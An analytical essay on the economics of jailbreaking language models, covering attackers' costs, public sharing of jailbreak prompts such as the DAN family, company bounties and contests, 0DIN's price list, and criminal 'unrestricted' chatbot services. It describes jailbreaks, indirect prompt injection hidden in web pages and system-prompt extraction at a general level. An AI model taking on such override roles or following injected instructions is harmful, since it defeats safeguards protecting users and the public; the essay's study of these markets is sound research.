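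Suppose there are two ways to find the same jailbreak. An automated search costs $300 in fees and takes half an hour to set up. Working by hand costs $5 in fees and takes seven hours. Measured in fees, working by hand is 60 times cheaper, and measured in hours, it is 14 times more expensive. If an hour of the attacker's time is worth w dollars, the full costs are

300 + 0.5w for the automated search, and 5 + 7w for working by hand

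Automated and manual searches cost the same when the searcher's time is worth about $45 an hour. For a student who values an hour at $10, the automated search costs $305 and the manual search $75. For a professional at $150 an hour, the automated search costs $375 and the manual search $1,055.

The choice of unit also changes which attackers look dangerous. Measuring cost in fees makes a skilled teenager with no money look more dangerous than a group that has a budget and the right software but no experts, and measuring it in hours reverses the order. A safeguard that doubled the number of automated attempts would cost the group another $300 and barely affect the teenager. For hobbyists who enjoy the search, w may be zero or negative.

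In practice most attackers combine manual work with automated prompting. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's team gets a refusal and then has a program send the model thousands of prompts until one works. Counting only expert hours leaves out the fees for those prompts. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which should let attackers replace more of their own time with computing.

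### Computing power

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures attacks by the computation they use. It borrows the term "work factor" from computer security, where it means the computational effort needed to break a system. An attack success rate can hide differences in this effort. If a test allows ten tries, a model that complies on the first try and one that complies on the tenth both have a 100% attack success rate.

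The researchers counted the arithmetic operations in every step of an attack, including those of any other model that helps with it. They calculated how much computation an attack needs, on average, to succeed on half of the requests. They tested three attack methods on ten models. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the most demanding method needed about 17 times as much computation as the simplest, and after ten steps it had succeeded on 73% of requests, compared with 94% for the simplest. Within a single model, the computation needed varied up to about fivefold between types of harm.

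All ten models are small and open-weight, with no company filters around them. Even the most demanding attack method took only one to three minutes per request on a single graphics card. The results are useful for comparing methods, but they can't be used to estimate the price of jailbreaking Fable 5.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost over $700,000 at an assumed $1 an hour. With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 10% of a set of cyber tasks while the safeguards were running, and none after OpenAI had fixed the weakness. A company has to look for as many weaknesses as it can, so an attacker would need to spend far less to find one.

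OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any such model, and aims to ensure that they take considerable time and effort to find. These prices go out of date as safeguards change. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Bans, identity checks and wrong answers

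Searching for a jailbreak involves sending a company hundreds or thousands of harmful requests, and the company may notice. OpenAI can review, restrict or ban an account that crosses its risk thresholds. It also makes GPT-6 Astra refuse more cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk, so early failures can make later attempts harder.

Replacing banned accounts can cost more than the fees. The $35 search in the example above involves 1,750 requests. If the company banned an account after every 100 requests and a new account cost $10, the attacker would spend about $170 on replacements. The rule for when a jailbreak is worthwhile includes the expected penalty per use, but these bans come before the first use, so they belong in the search cost. FAR.AI's estimates don't include the cost of replacing accounts.

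Identity checks make accounts harder to replace. OpenAI reserves its more permissive cyber tools for verified people and organizations, and anyone it bans from using them can't regain access just by signing up with a new email address. A criminal could use a false or stolen identity, but that costs money too and adds another way to get caught.

The attacker also has to judge whether an answer is good, which is difficult. Jailbreaking does not seem to make the answers much worse. With OpenAI's best jailbreak and blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the cyber tasks, compared with 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak. But FAR.AI's graders had checklists of what a harmful answer should contain, and in biology they still missed a third of the responses that people had labeled as jailbreaks. Neither the graders nor the people checked whether the answers were correct, only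 whether they were specific enough for an expert to assess. A novice would have to find an expert, test the answer in practice or take it on trust.

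## Why do people give jailbreaks away?

Many people who find a working jailbreak post it online rather than keep it private or try to sell it. Anyone can then copy it for free, and the company that made the model can read it too. People were doing this within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and for the first year researchers could follow much of the sharing because it was public.

### A year of shared prompts

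Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (group chats), three websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had labeled them that way. Three people checked a sample of 400 and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks, but they judged only what each prompt was for, not whether it worked.

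The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 (79%) shared a jailbreak only once. Another 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with an average of nine each. The busiest posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly moved on to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Even so, the 28 regulars can account for only about 18% of the total, so most of the supply came from people who didn't stay long. (Some of them may have used several accounts, or posted more on sites the researchers didn't cover.)

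To see how prompts developed, the researchers grouped them by wording. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into another, linked sufficiently similar pairs, and used an algorithm to sort the linked prompts into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared prompts from each of these smaller families, on two sources over 42 days. The larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days.

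Shen and colleagues suggest that some jailbreaks spread widely because they work. Their own tests only partly support this. Widely shared jailbreaks succeeded somewhat more often, but many effective ones did not spread. On the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, prompts from the eleven largest families succeeded 69% of the time on average, compared with 64% for a sample from the smaller families. The gap was wider in the share of tested prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time, which was 27% for large families and 12% for small ones.

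Families of jailbreak prompts usually began on Reddit or Discord. The earliest, DAN (for "Do Anything Now"), appeared on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. Jailbreaks tended to reach websites last, with an average lag of 23 days.

Through August, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks, but from September websites supplied more than 75%. The largest was FlowGPT, where users share prompts of all kinds. Shen and colleagues found that people had begun to package a prompt with a model and offer the two as a service on such sites, and were using Reddit and Discord more to promote them.

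Some of the shift may also reflect a change in what people were posting. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, relabeled 2,674 prompts from a larger version of the same dataset. It set aside 1,036 from FlowGPT that served a single purpose, often long stories meant to produce explicit content. Only about a third of the 2,674 were general jailbreaks that a person could combine with their own request.

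### How long a shared jailbreak lasted

Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the eleven largest families on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free ChatGPT. With each prompt, they asked 390 questions five times each. The questions covered 13 areas that OpenAI's policy restricted, from malware to legal advice. The table shows the share of questions the model answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average shared jailbreak | Best shared jailbreak |
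|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The success rate without a jailbreak is high because the model answered most questions on subjects such as political lobbying anyway. For questions about illegal activity, jailbreaks raised the success rate on the March version from 5% to 52%.

Between March and June, being public seems to have barely reduced how well these prompts worked. Five of them worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five stayed online for over 240 days. By November, the success rates of 39 of the 55 prompts had fallen below 10%. Adding a shared jailbreak to a question now made the model less likely to answer than asking the question alone, and the model would not add 1 and 1 with one of the failed prompts attached.

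Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard against the prompts themselves. Reworded versions succeeded more often than the originals, and three prompts from the smaller families, two of them from Discord, still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

### What the sharer gets

Economists have studied a similar puzzle in open-source software, which skilled programmers write and give away. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argue that this can be in a programmer's own interest. Fixing a bug may help with the programmer's other work, and it may be fun. Later rewards include recognition from other programmers, job offers and access to venture capital. They call these a signaling incentive, because they depend on other people seeing how good the programmer is. The incentive is stronger when the right audience can see the result, when effort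 greatly affects the result, and when the result reveals talent.

Jailbreaks are visible, since a screenshot of a model doing something forbidden needs little explanation. Pliny the Liberator, the anonymous hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch, has received several of the rewards on Lerner and Tirole's list. TIME named Pliny one of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2025, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave Pliny an unconditional grant.

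Signaling does not explain the 79% who posted once, because a single post under a made-up name builds very little reputation. It probably matters more to them that pasting a prompt into a post takes a minute and they still have the prompt afterwards, so a few friendly replies may be reason enough. Someone who thinks the companies restrict too much also gets some satisfaction from every stranger who uses the prompt.

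Eric von Hippel's *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) is about people who improve products for their own use. In one of his examples, windsurfers added foot straps to their boards so that they could stay on during jumps. Such people often let others copy their improvements for free, which von Hippel calls free revealing. He argues that this is often their best practical option, because licensing an idea is expensive and a secret that several people know gets out as soon as one of them talks. Jailbreaks are also hard to sell because buyers can't be sure that a prompt works until they see it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay.

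People who reveal an improvement may also get a better version back. Shen and colleagues found that the comments under jailbreak posts were often about whether the prompt worked. Users of JailbreakChat, a website that collected jailbreaks, voted on them.

*JailbreaksOverTime* recovered the 2023 votes on 76 jailbreaks from 188 archived copies of the site, and used them to simulate which jailbreaks people would have tried each day. It assumed that novices choose a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its net votes, and that experienced users choose one with a probability proportional to how fast its votes are rising. Suppose three jailbreaks have 600, 300 and 100 votes and are gaining 0, 10 and 30 a day. A novice would pick the first 60% of the time, while an experienced user would never pick it and would pick the third 75% of the time. Nobody has checked these assumptions against real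 users, but it is plausible that the votes helped newcomers find something that had worked for many people and helped regulars see what was working that week.

An AI company that notices a jailbreak tries to stop it from working. By contrast, a manufacturer that noticed foot straps could build them into its boards, and the surfers who had invented them could then buy a better board.

### When it pays to keep quiet

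People who want to go on using a jailbreak therefore have to set the benefits of posting it against the shorter life it may have afterwards. Posting is worthwhile when

G + m′·T′ > m·T

where

- G is the value of the reputation, thanks and satisfaction that come from posting;
- m is what the jailbreak is worth to its finder per day while it stays secret, and T the number of days it then lasts;
- m′ and T′ are the same quantities after posting. Other people's improvements can make m′ larger than m, but T′ is usually shorter than T.

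Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jailbreak lasts 100 days if kept secret and 20 if posted, and that feedback on the post makes it 20% more valuable per day. A fraudster who earns $50 a day from it would make $5,000 by keeping it secret and $1,200 by posting it, so a good reception would have to be worth more than $3,800 to them. A hobbyist who gets 20 cents' worth of fun a day would get $20 worth by keeping it secret and $4.80 worth by posting it, and may well value a good reception at more than the $15.20 difference. If posted jailbreaks lasted 80 days, the fraudster's loss from posting would shrink to $200.

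In the first half of 2023, published prompts kept working for months, so even heavy users lost little by sharing them. They can lose much more now. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a filter against the technique that Amazon's researchers had found that same month.

Posting a jailbreak can also make similar ones easier to detect. *JailbreaksOverTime* trained a detector on the first month of its 2023 data and tested it on the following nine months. Without any updates, the detector caught 98% of the jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless prompts. With weekly retraining, it caught 99.8%. Public jailbreaks evidently changed slowly, so anyone who posted one also revealed a lot about similar ones, including any that other people were trying to keep private.

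Some people on Discord tried to keep their jailbreaks private. One family of prompts, which Shen and colleagues call Anarchy, took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the comments, the researchers found users asking each other not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

An agreement like this gets harder to keep as the group grows. Suppose each of k members has a probability p of leaking the jailbreak on any given day, and there is a probability d that the company or some outsider finds it independently. If these probabilities are small, the jailbreak stays secret for an average of roughly

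1/(d + k·p) days.

With d at 0.5% and p at 0.01%, a group of ten keeps its secret for about 167 days, and a group of a thousand keeps it for less than ten days. But a group that wants votes, comments and new variants needs many members, so it has to give up some secrecy.

Shen and colleagues could read the Anarchy prompts because they found the Discord servers through a public directory. Their study would have missed groups that admitted only people their members already knew, and these groups may have the jailbreaks that people have the most reason to keep secret.

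The same problem affects later work. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 prompts from online communities between January and May 2025 and rated them on a risk scale from 0 to 100. None scored above 47, and the researchers conclude that severe threats are rare in public forums. They may be right, but people with severe jailbreaks also have the most reason not to post them. A third of the score depends on how widely a community has adopted a prompt, so a jailbreak that nobody had shared could score at most 66, just below the high-risk threshold of 67.

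### Where people share now

Gasmi and colleagues collected 43% of their prompts from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from the code-hosting site GitHub and 8% from security forums. Their sources didn't include prompt-sharing websites such as FlowGPT, which dominated in late 2023, so these figures aren't proof that people had moved back from those websites.

The researchers tried each prompt in 71 altered forms on nine commercial models, and about 2% of attempts succeeded. Prompts from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time and those from GitHub 1.3%. Gasmi and colleagues attribute Discord's higher rate to its live chat, which lets people refine an attack together quickly. Secrecy could also explain the difference, if companies see less of what people post on Discord and so block less of it.

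In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the best-known public forum for jailbreaks, apparently without warning (PiunikaWeb, 2025). The forum had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it and more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it. Reddit cited its Rule 8, which usually covers interfering with the normal use of the site.

At about the same time, Pliny noticed that X was changing its terms of service. From January 15, 2026, the new terms would forbid jailbreaking and similar ways of overriding safety controls, and users who broke them could lose their accounts. Losing an account is a substantial penalty for someone whose reputation depends on an audience on X.

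PiunikaWeb says that many of the displaced Reddit users went to Discord, and that some moved their prompts to decentralized platforms, which it doesn't name. Others use channels that were never very public. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), an alert from a security company, describes people discussing and offering jailbreaks for Claude models on the messaging app Telegram. It also describes a Russian-language post that appeared on a dark web forum one day after Fable 5's release. The writer claimed to have extracted and bypassed the model's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it). These are the posters' own claims, and anyone offering a jailbreak has a reason to exaggerate.

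Reddit's ban probably most affected people who would have posted only once. Someone who shares a prompt because it takes a minute may not bother to look for an invitation to a Discord server, but a regular will. If so, far fewer people now share jailbreaks in public, while the supply of good ones may have fallen much less. AI companies have also lost a place where they could read new jailbreaks for free.

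### A jailbreak announced but not released

In July 2026 Pliny announced a universal jailbreak but chose not to release it, partly for fear that publication would lead to bans on models.

One jailbreak has already led to every user losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks, though accounts differ on which jailbreak it was. The June export controls applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it kept both models suspended for everyone from June 12 until July 1. 0DIN, which keeps a catalog of known jailbreaks, blamed the suspension on the Fable 5 jailbreak that Pliny had publicized a few days earlier. Other accounts, including Anthropic's, attribute it to the finding by Amazon's researchers.

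A ban on a model is worse for a jailbreaker than a patch. After a patch, the finder can look for another way in, but a ban takes away the model and makes every other jailbreak for it useless, including the ones people had kept to themselves. 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 partway through its tests, after 11 of its cataloged jailbreaks had worked on the model.

Pliny could get some of the credit and avoid most of the risk by announcing the jailbreak without releasing it. Outsiders couldn't test the prompt, though, so they would have to trust Pliny. Pliny has a long record of jailbreaks, but screenshots would not necessarily prove the claim, as the dispute over the June claim about Fable 5 showed. If Pliny showed a company the prompt, the company could check the claim, but it could also block the prompt.

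## What do AI companies pay for jailbreaks?

AI companies offer up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in a field such as biological weapons, usually only to people they have approved in advance. They pay little or nothing for most other jailbreaks. People who find jailbreaks can also enter a contest, take a job looking for them, or sell them to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

### Prizes for universal jailbreaks

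In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot output. Anthropic had been paying invited outsiders for some of these flaws, and that month it began offering up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas. In July 2025, OpenAI introduced a bounty for jailbreaks in biology and chemistry.

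| Program | Top reward | What counts as success | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $15,000 | One jailbreak that gets detailed answers to ten questions | Invited researchers |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | $20,000 | One jailbreak that gets detailed answers to eight questions | Anyone |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $25,000 | A verified universal jailbreak on weapons topics | Invited researchers, including successful applicants |
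| OpenAI, July and August 2025 | $25,000 | One prompt that gets answers to ten questions | Invited researchers and approved applicants |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | $25,000 | One prompt that gets answers to five questions | Invited researchers and approved applicants |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biology challenge | Approved applicants |

Both companies mostly use outsiders' jailbreaks to test the safeguards for their newest models. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a program that gave participants access to unreleased filters. Anthropic said it limited the program to invited participants so that it could respond to them quickly.

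OpenAI's 2025 bounty for GPT-5 included a $10,000 prize for the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) dropped that prize and cut the number of questions to five. The shorter test is easier to pass with an imperfect jailbreak. If a prompt works on each question 90% of the time, independently, it has a 35% chance of getting all ten answers and a 59% chance of getting all five. The prompt also has to work in a new chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation.

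In July 2026 OpenAI turned the bounty into a permanent private program and doubled the reward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a nondisclosure agreement if accepted. The agreement for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a winner could not publish the jailbreak or explain how it worked. OpenAI's announcements list the prizes but do not mention any winners.

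### What the $172,000 is for

OpenAI announced much larger rewards in November 2026, but they are almost certainly for security flaws only. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a program for vulnerabilities in the company's software. OpenAI pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. Bonuses for good reports and for loyalty can bring the total to $172,000.

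OpenAI has kept jailbreaks out of its security bounty since 2023. In the program's rules at the time, as quoted by TechTarget, OpenAI wrote that safety problems in a model are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Its policy on assigning public identifiers to security flaws also excludes jailbreaks. But a universal biology jailbreak can earn $50,000, more than the base reward for an ordinary critical security flaw.

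In March 2026 OpenAI opened a separate public bounty for safety problems, with rewards of up to $7,500, according to Tom Quinn of the news site DIGIT. It also excludes jailbreaks and refers people who find them to the private programs, but it pays for model output that reveals proprietary information about reasoning. Rival AI labs have tried to get the same kind of information from Claude, so OpenAI pays the public for at least one kind of jailbreak, though it doesn't call it that.

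Anthropic likewise excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty. People can report them by email, but Anthropic doesn't promise to pay, and it forbids researchers from demanding payment as a condition of disclosing a flaw. Since July 2026 it has had a separate channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, but it didn't name a reward when it announced the channel.

### Mozilla's price list

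Mozilla's *0Din* (2024) launched a bounty for flaws in other companies' models, including jailbreaks. The program, now written 0DIN, also keeps the catalog of known jailbreaks. It offers companies a scanner for testing their AI systems, so it has a commercial use for the flaws it buys.

0DIN's *Program Scope*, a price list that covers models up to Fable 5, offers $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak of a model's safeguards and $15,000 for extracting the model's parameters. For Claude models, 0DIN pays nothing for jailbreaks that only obtain help with illegal drugs, such as the methamphetamine recipe that hobbyists use as a target. Its October 2026 terms rate jailbreaks from low to high severity and offer up to $5,000 for those rated high.

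Any adult can submit a jailbreak to 0DIN, apart from people in sanctioned countries and those who work for Mozilla or the model's developer. To get paid, they must show government photo identification, though they can stay anonymous in public. The jailbreak must be unpublished and work on the latest generation of a model. Finders must keep it confidential for two weeks while 0DIN checks it. If they agree to sell it, they must keep it confidential until 0DIN publishes it, which 0DIN does once it thinks the jailbreak no longer matters for mainstream models.

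A buyer who has seen a jailbreak no longer needs to pay for it. 0DIN partly solves this problem by having the finder send only a general summary at first. It replies within three business days with a likely price range, and the finder then decides whether to send the details. The finder still has to trust 0DIN, because it sets the final payment at its own discretion.

When several people report the same low-severity jailbreak, the first gets the full bounty, the second gets half and the third gets a fifth, so a $500 bounty would pay them $500, $250 and $100. For more serious jailbreaks, people who report within seven days of the first finder share a single bounty.

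### Contests and jobs

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company, tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and runs public contests on its Arena platform. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company's largest contest yet opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. That would be $20 for each of the roughly 15,000 members of the Arena's Discord community, though many of them won't have entered.

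The contest is for indirect prompt injection. Unlike in jailbreaking, the attacker targets someone else's AI agent, hiding instructions in a web page or forum post in the hope that the agent will read and follow them. In the first Arena contest, in September 2024, people attacked chatbots directly. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that models from Chinese labs were often broken within minutes, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's took many hours but were usually broken within about a day.

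The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. But the community hasn't shrunk, although he says it would have without a lot of effort by Gray Swan. He also runs a company that sells such expertise, so he benefits if people think it is scarce. Still, he believes an undergraduate from a nontechnical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. The new Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates.

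Gray Swan may invite the best contestants to work on tests for clients. It also runs private arenas for vetted people who sign nondisclosure agreements, and some of these arenas use models without safeguards. For these people, a contest is partly a way to get work, so they can gain more than the prize money.

AI companies also employ people to attack their own models. They pay these employees even when a search for a jailbreak fails, whereas contest entrants bear the cost of their own failed searches.

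### What an entrant can expect

Anthropic published the results of its February 2025 jailbreaking contest, so we can estimate an entrant's return. Contestants had a week to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports 339 participants, about 3,700 hours of work and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four entrants succeeded on all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

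The expected return is the chance of winning multiplied by the average prize:

4/339 × $13,750 ≈ $162

Participants spent an average of about 11 hours each, so they earned roughly $15 an hour on average, but 335 of them earned nothing. Someone who valued their time at $50 an hour would have needed about a 4% chance of winning to break even, more than three times the average chance.

The average of $162 per participant is more than entrants had reason to expect. Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, and they initially totaled $30,000, or about $88 per participant. It later decided to pay the other two winners as well. All 339 participants passed the first question, so the count may also leave out people who tried and gave up, and including them would lower the average.

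In the earlier bounty program, 183 people worked for more than 3,000 hours over two months, and none found a universal jailbreak. Averaged over the hours from both that program and the contest, the $55,000 comes to about $8 an hour.

These averages combine people with very different levels of skill. A strong jailbreaker might have had a 20% chance of winning a prize in the contest, for an expected $2,750 at the average prize, while most people probably had almost no chance. The contest was cheap for Anthropic. At an assumed $150 an hour, 3,700 hours of professional work would have cost $555,000, although professionals would presumably have needed fewer hours. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* quotes one of the winners on the "high return on investment" of such challenges, and that seems right for the company.

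### Do bounties keep jailbreaks out of circulation?

A finder who can post a jailbreak or keep it for their own use now has a third option, which is to report it. Reporting is the best of the three when

a·B + R > the larger of G + m′·T′ and m·T

where B is the bounty, a the chance of receiving it and R whatever recognition the program allows. The other terms are the values of posting and of keeping quiet, as before.

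If the hobbyist and the fraudster from the earlier example each have an even chance of a $500 bounty, their expected payment is $250. That is more than the $20 worth of fun the hobbyist would get from keeping the jailbreak secret, and probably worth more than a good reception online, but it is far less than the $5,000 the fraudster would make. An even chance of OpenAI's $50,000 bounty would be worth more than that, but a jailbreak for writing phishing emails doesn't qualify, and the fraudster would have to apply under a real name.

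Bounties therefore compete mainly with free public release. They will be least attractive to people who jailbreak on principle or for an audience, because a nondisclosure agreement stops them from publishing their methods. They can still get public credit, since Anthropic named the contest winners and 0DIN has a public leaderboard.

Nobody seems to have measured how many jailbreaks have stayed off the internet because of bounties. People kept sharing jailbreaks publicly after bounties began. Reddit's main jailbreak forum lasted until Reddit banned it in December 2025, over a year after Anthropic's and Mozilla's programs started. Many of its members probably wanted fiction or amusement, and no bounty pays for the jailbreaks they were using.

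Buying a jailbreak also does little unless it leads to a fix, since the finder still knows it and other people can find it independently. When 0DIN ran its catalog against three successive Claude models, 130 known jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5. The number fell with each release, but many jailbreaks still worked after at least one. Anthropic may not have known about all of them, because 0DIN gives developers an overview and sends the full report only to those that ask for it.

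Bounties could even increase the supply of jailbreaks. The offer of money leads people to search who otherwise wouldn't, and most of them win nothing but gain practice. I think this effect is probably small compared with the value of finding flaws early, but no one has good numbers on it.

### The comparison with iPhones

Exploit brokers also buy ways to break into devices, which they resell mostly to governments. In 2015 the broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone through a web page or text message. When Apple started its own bounty a year later, the top reward was $200,000. By 2019 Zerodium was offering $2 million and Apple $1 million. Apple raised its top reward to $2 million in 2025, with bonuses that could take it above $5 million, so it is now less clear that brokers pay more than vendors.

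An iPhone jailbreak removes Apple's restrictions on what the owner can install. It relies on some of the same flaws as spyware. Hobbyists released jailbreaks for free for years, but these have become rarer, and a common explanation is that people who find the flaws now sell them.

The timing supports only a weak version of this claim. In September 2019, when brokers were already offering $2 million, a researcher gave away an exploit that worked on most iPhones up to the iPhone X and that Apple could not fix with a software update. In May 2020, hackers released a free jailbreak for the latest version of iOS. That month, Zerodium said it would temporarily stop buying several types of iPhone exploit because it had received too many.

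Scarcity may also explain the price. As Apple made the iPhone harder to break into, working exploits would have become rarer and more expensive even if nobody had switched from giving them away to selling them. Apple also added features that people had once jailbroken their phones to get, which reduced demand for jailbreaks. The largest rewards were for remote attacks, whereas a hobbyist can use a jailbreak that requires physical access to the phone. High prices probably persuaded some finders to sell, but we can't tell how many.

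### Why a broker would pay less for a jailbreak

An AI company runs its model on its own servers, so it can block a jailbreak for every user at once. Apple has to send out an update to fix a flaw in the iPhone, and phones stay vulnerable until their owners install it. The AI company can also see the jailbreak in use because every request passes through its systems, whereas a spyware customer's attack on a phone doesn't normally go through Apple.

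If a buyer gains v dollars a day from an exploit, its total value is roughly

v/(d + u·s)

where d is the daily chance that the developer learns of it from someone else and fixes it, u the number of uses per day, and s the chance that any one use leads to a fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phone exploit and a jailbreak are each worth $1,000 a day and that d is 0.1% for both. With ten uses a day and an s of 0.01%, the phone exploit lasts about 500 days and is worth $500,000. With a hundred uses a day and an s of 0.05%, the jailbreak lasts about 20 days and is worth $20,000.

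This argument assumes that a company can fix a jailbreak once it sees it. Anthropic says software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Its filter against the technique from Amazon's researchers also blocked harmless coding requests more often. A company may tolerate a minor jailbreak if the fix would annoy too many customers. The jailbreaks that survived from one Claude model to the next suggest some last much longer than 20 days.

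Jailbreaks also have closer substitutes than software exploits do. A government that wants to read a particular person's messages may have no alternative to an exploit, but one that wants help writing malware can use an open-weight model instead of a jailbreak.

Rival AI labs might pay more, because they can use a jailbreak many times before it stops working. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba. If a technique for extracting Claude's reasoning made each exchange worth a tenth of a cent more, the technique would be worth about $151,000. But a lab that can run a campaign of that size can also search for its own jailbreaks, so it has little need for a broker.

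## What do criminals buy when they buy an unrestricted chatbot?

Criminals who can't find a jailbreak, or don't want to look for one, can rent a chatbot advertised as unrestricted. These chatbots have names such as WormGPT and Kriminal, and many sellers claim to have built their own model. In several cases, researchers paid for access and received nothing. When they were able to examine a service, they nearly always found that it was a wrapper around another company's model.

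### The first market survey

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this market. The researchers searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for 145 keywords related to language models and collected 13,353 listings up to October 2023. They filtered these with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand, which left 25 listings for 14 services. One seller had posted 11 of the 25. The first service appeared in April 2023, and the number of listings rose from two to twelve during July and August.

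Most of the services charged by the month. The researchers report prices from $5 to $199, and note that the most expensive chatbot cost half as much as the Charybdis worm, a piece of malware priced at $399. This comparison makes the chatbots look cheaper than they were, because the worm is a finished program that the buyer pays for once. Two months of the $199 chatbot cost about the same, and the buyer still has to use the chatbot to write a worm.

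Lin and colleagues also found that services based on jailbreaks often cost less than those based on altered models. CodeGPT and MakerGPT, two of the jailbreak services, each cost ten of the Hack Forums site's own tokens. But some prices didn't fit this pattern. XXXGPT, which also used a jailbreak, cost $90 a month, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and ran on an older OpenAI model that the researchers said had never been trained to refuse.

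The researchers could estimate income for only one service, WormGPT, because they found two cryptocurrency addresses used only for that service. Between July 20 and September 12, 2023, the addresses received 84 payments worth $28,325, or about $16,000 a month.

The average payment was $337, but the 27 payments to the Bitcoin address averaged $992 and the 57 to the Ethereum address averaged $27. According to Enterprise Security Tech, WormGPT's prices ran from €60 a month to €5,000 for a private version, so a few large purchases may account for much of the Bitcoin. Lin and colleagues say they checked that the amounts fitted the advertised prices, but $27 is less than the price of one month's access, so at least some of the Ethereum payments can't have been for an ordinary subscription at those prices.

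At most 84 customers paid through these addresses, and fewer if anyone renewed. Some may not have got what they paid for. WormGPT's developer announced in August that the project was closing, but a payment arrived as late as September 12. Lin and colleagues also paid for WormGPT and never received access.

### What the money bought

Lin and colleagues asked each seller for a free trial copy and paid only if they didn't get one. They got two services free and paid for ten more, of which they received seven. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took payment and sent nothing, although their websites promised automatic access. One of these three services was the most expensive in the study. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when the researchers asked what it could do, and refused to sell.

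The researchers took 31 requests from the sellers' own advertisements and made each one three times to each of the nine services they could use. The table shows the share of answers that passed basic checks.

| Service | Price | Code that compiled | Readable phishing emails | Working phishing pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | 65% | 87% | 33% |
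| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% | 93% | 20% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 100% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 29% | 27% | 13% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | 21% | 87% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |

The researchers found no clear relation between price and quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month, but its code compiled less than half as often as that of Evil-GPT, which cost $10. The three services that the researchers class as jailbreak-based averaged only 15% on code. But EscapeGPT did best, and its network traffic suggested that it too was sending requests to GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak attached.

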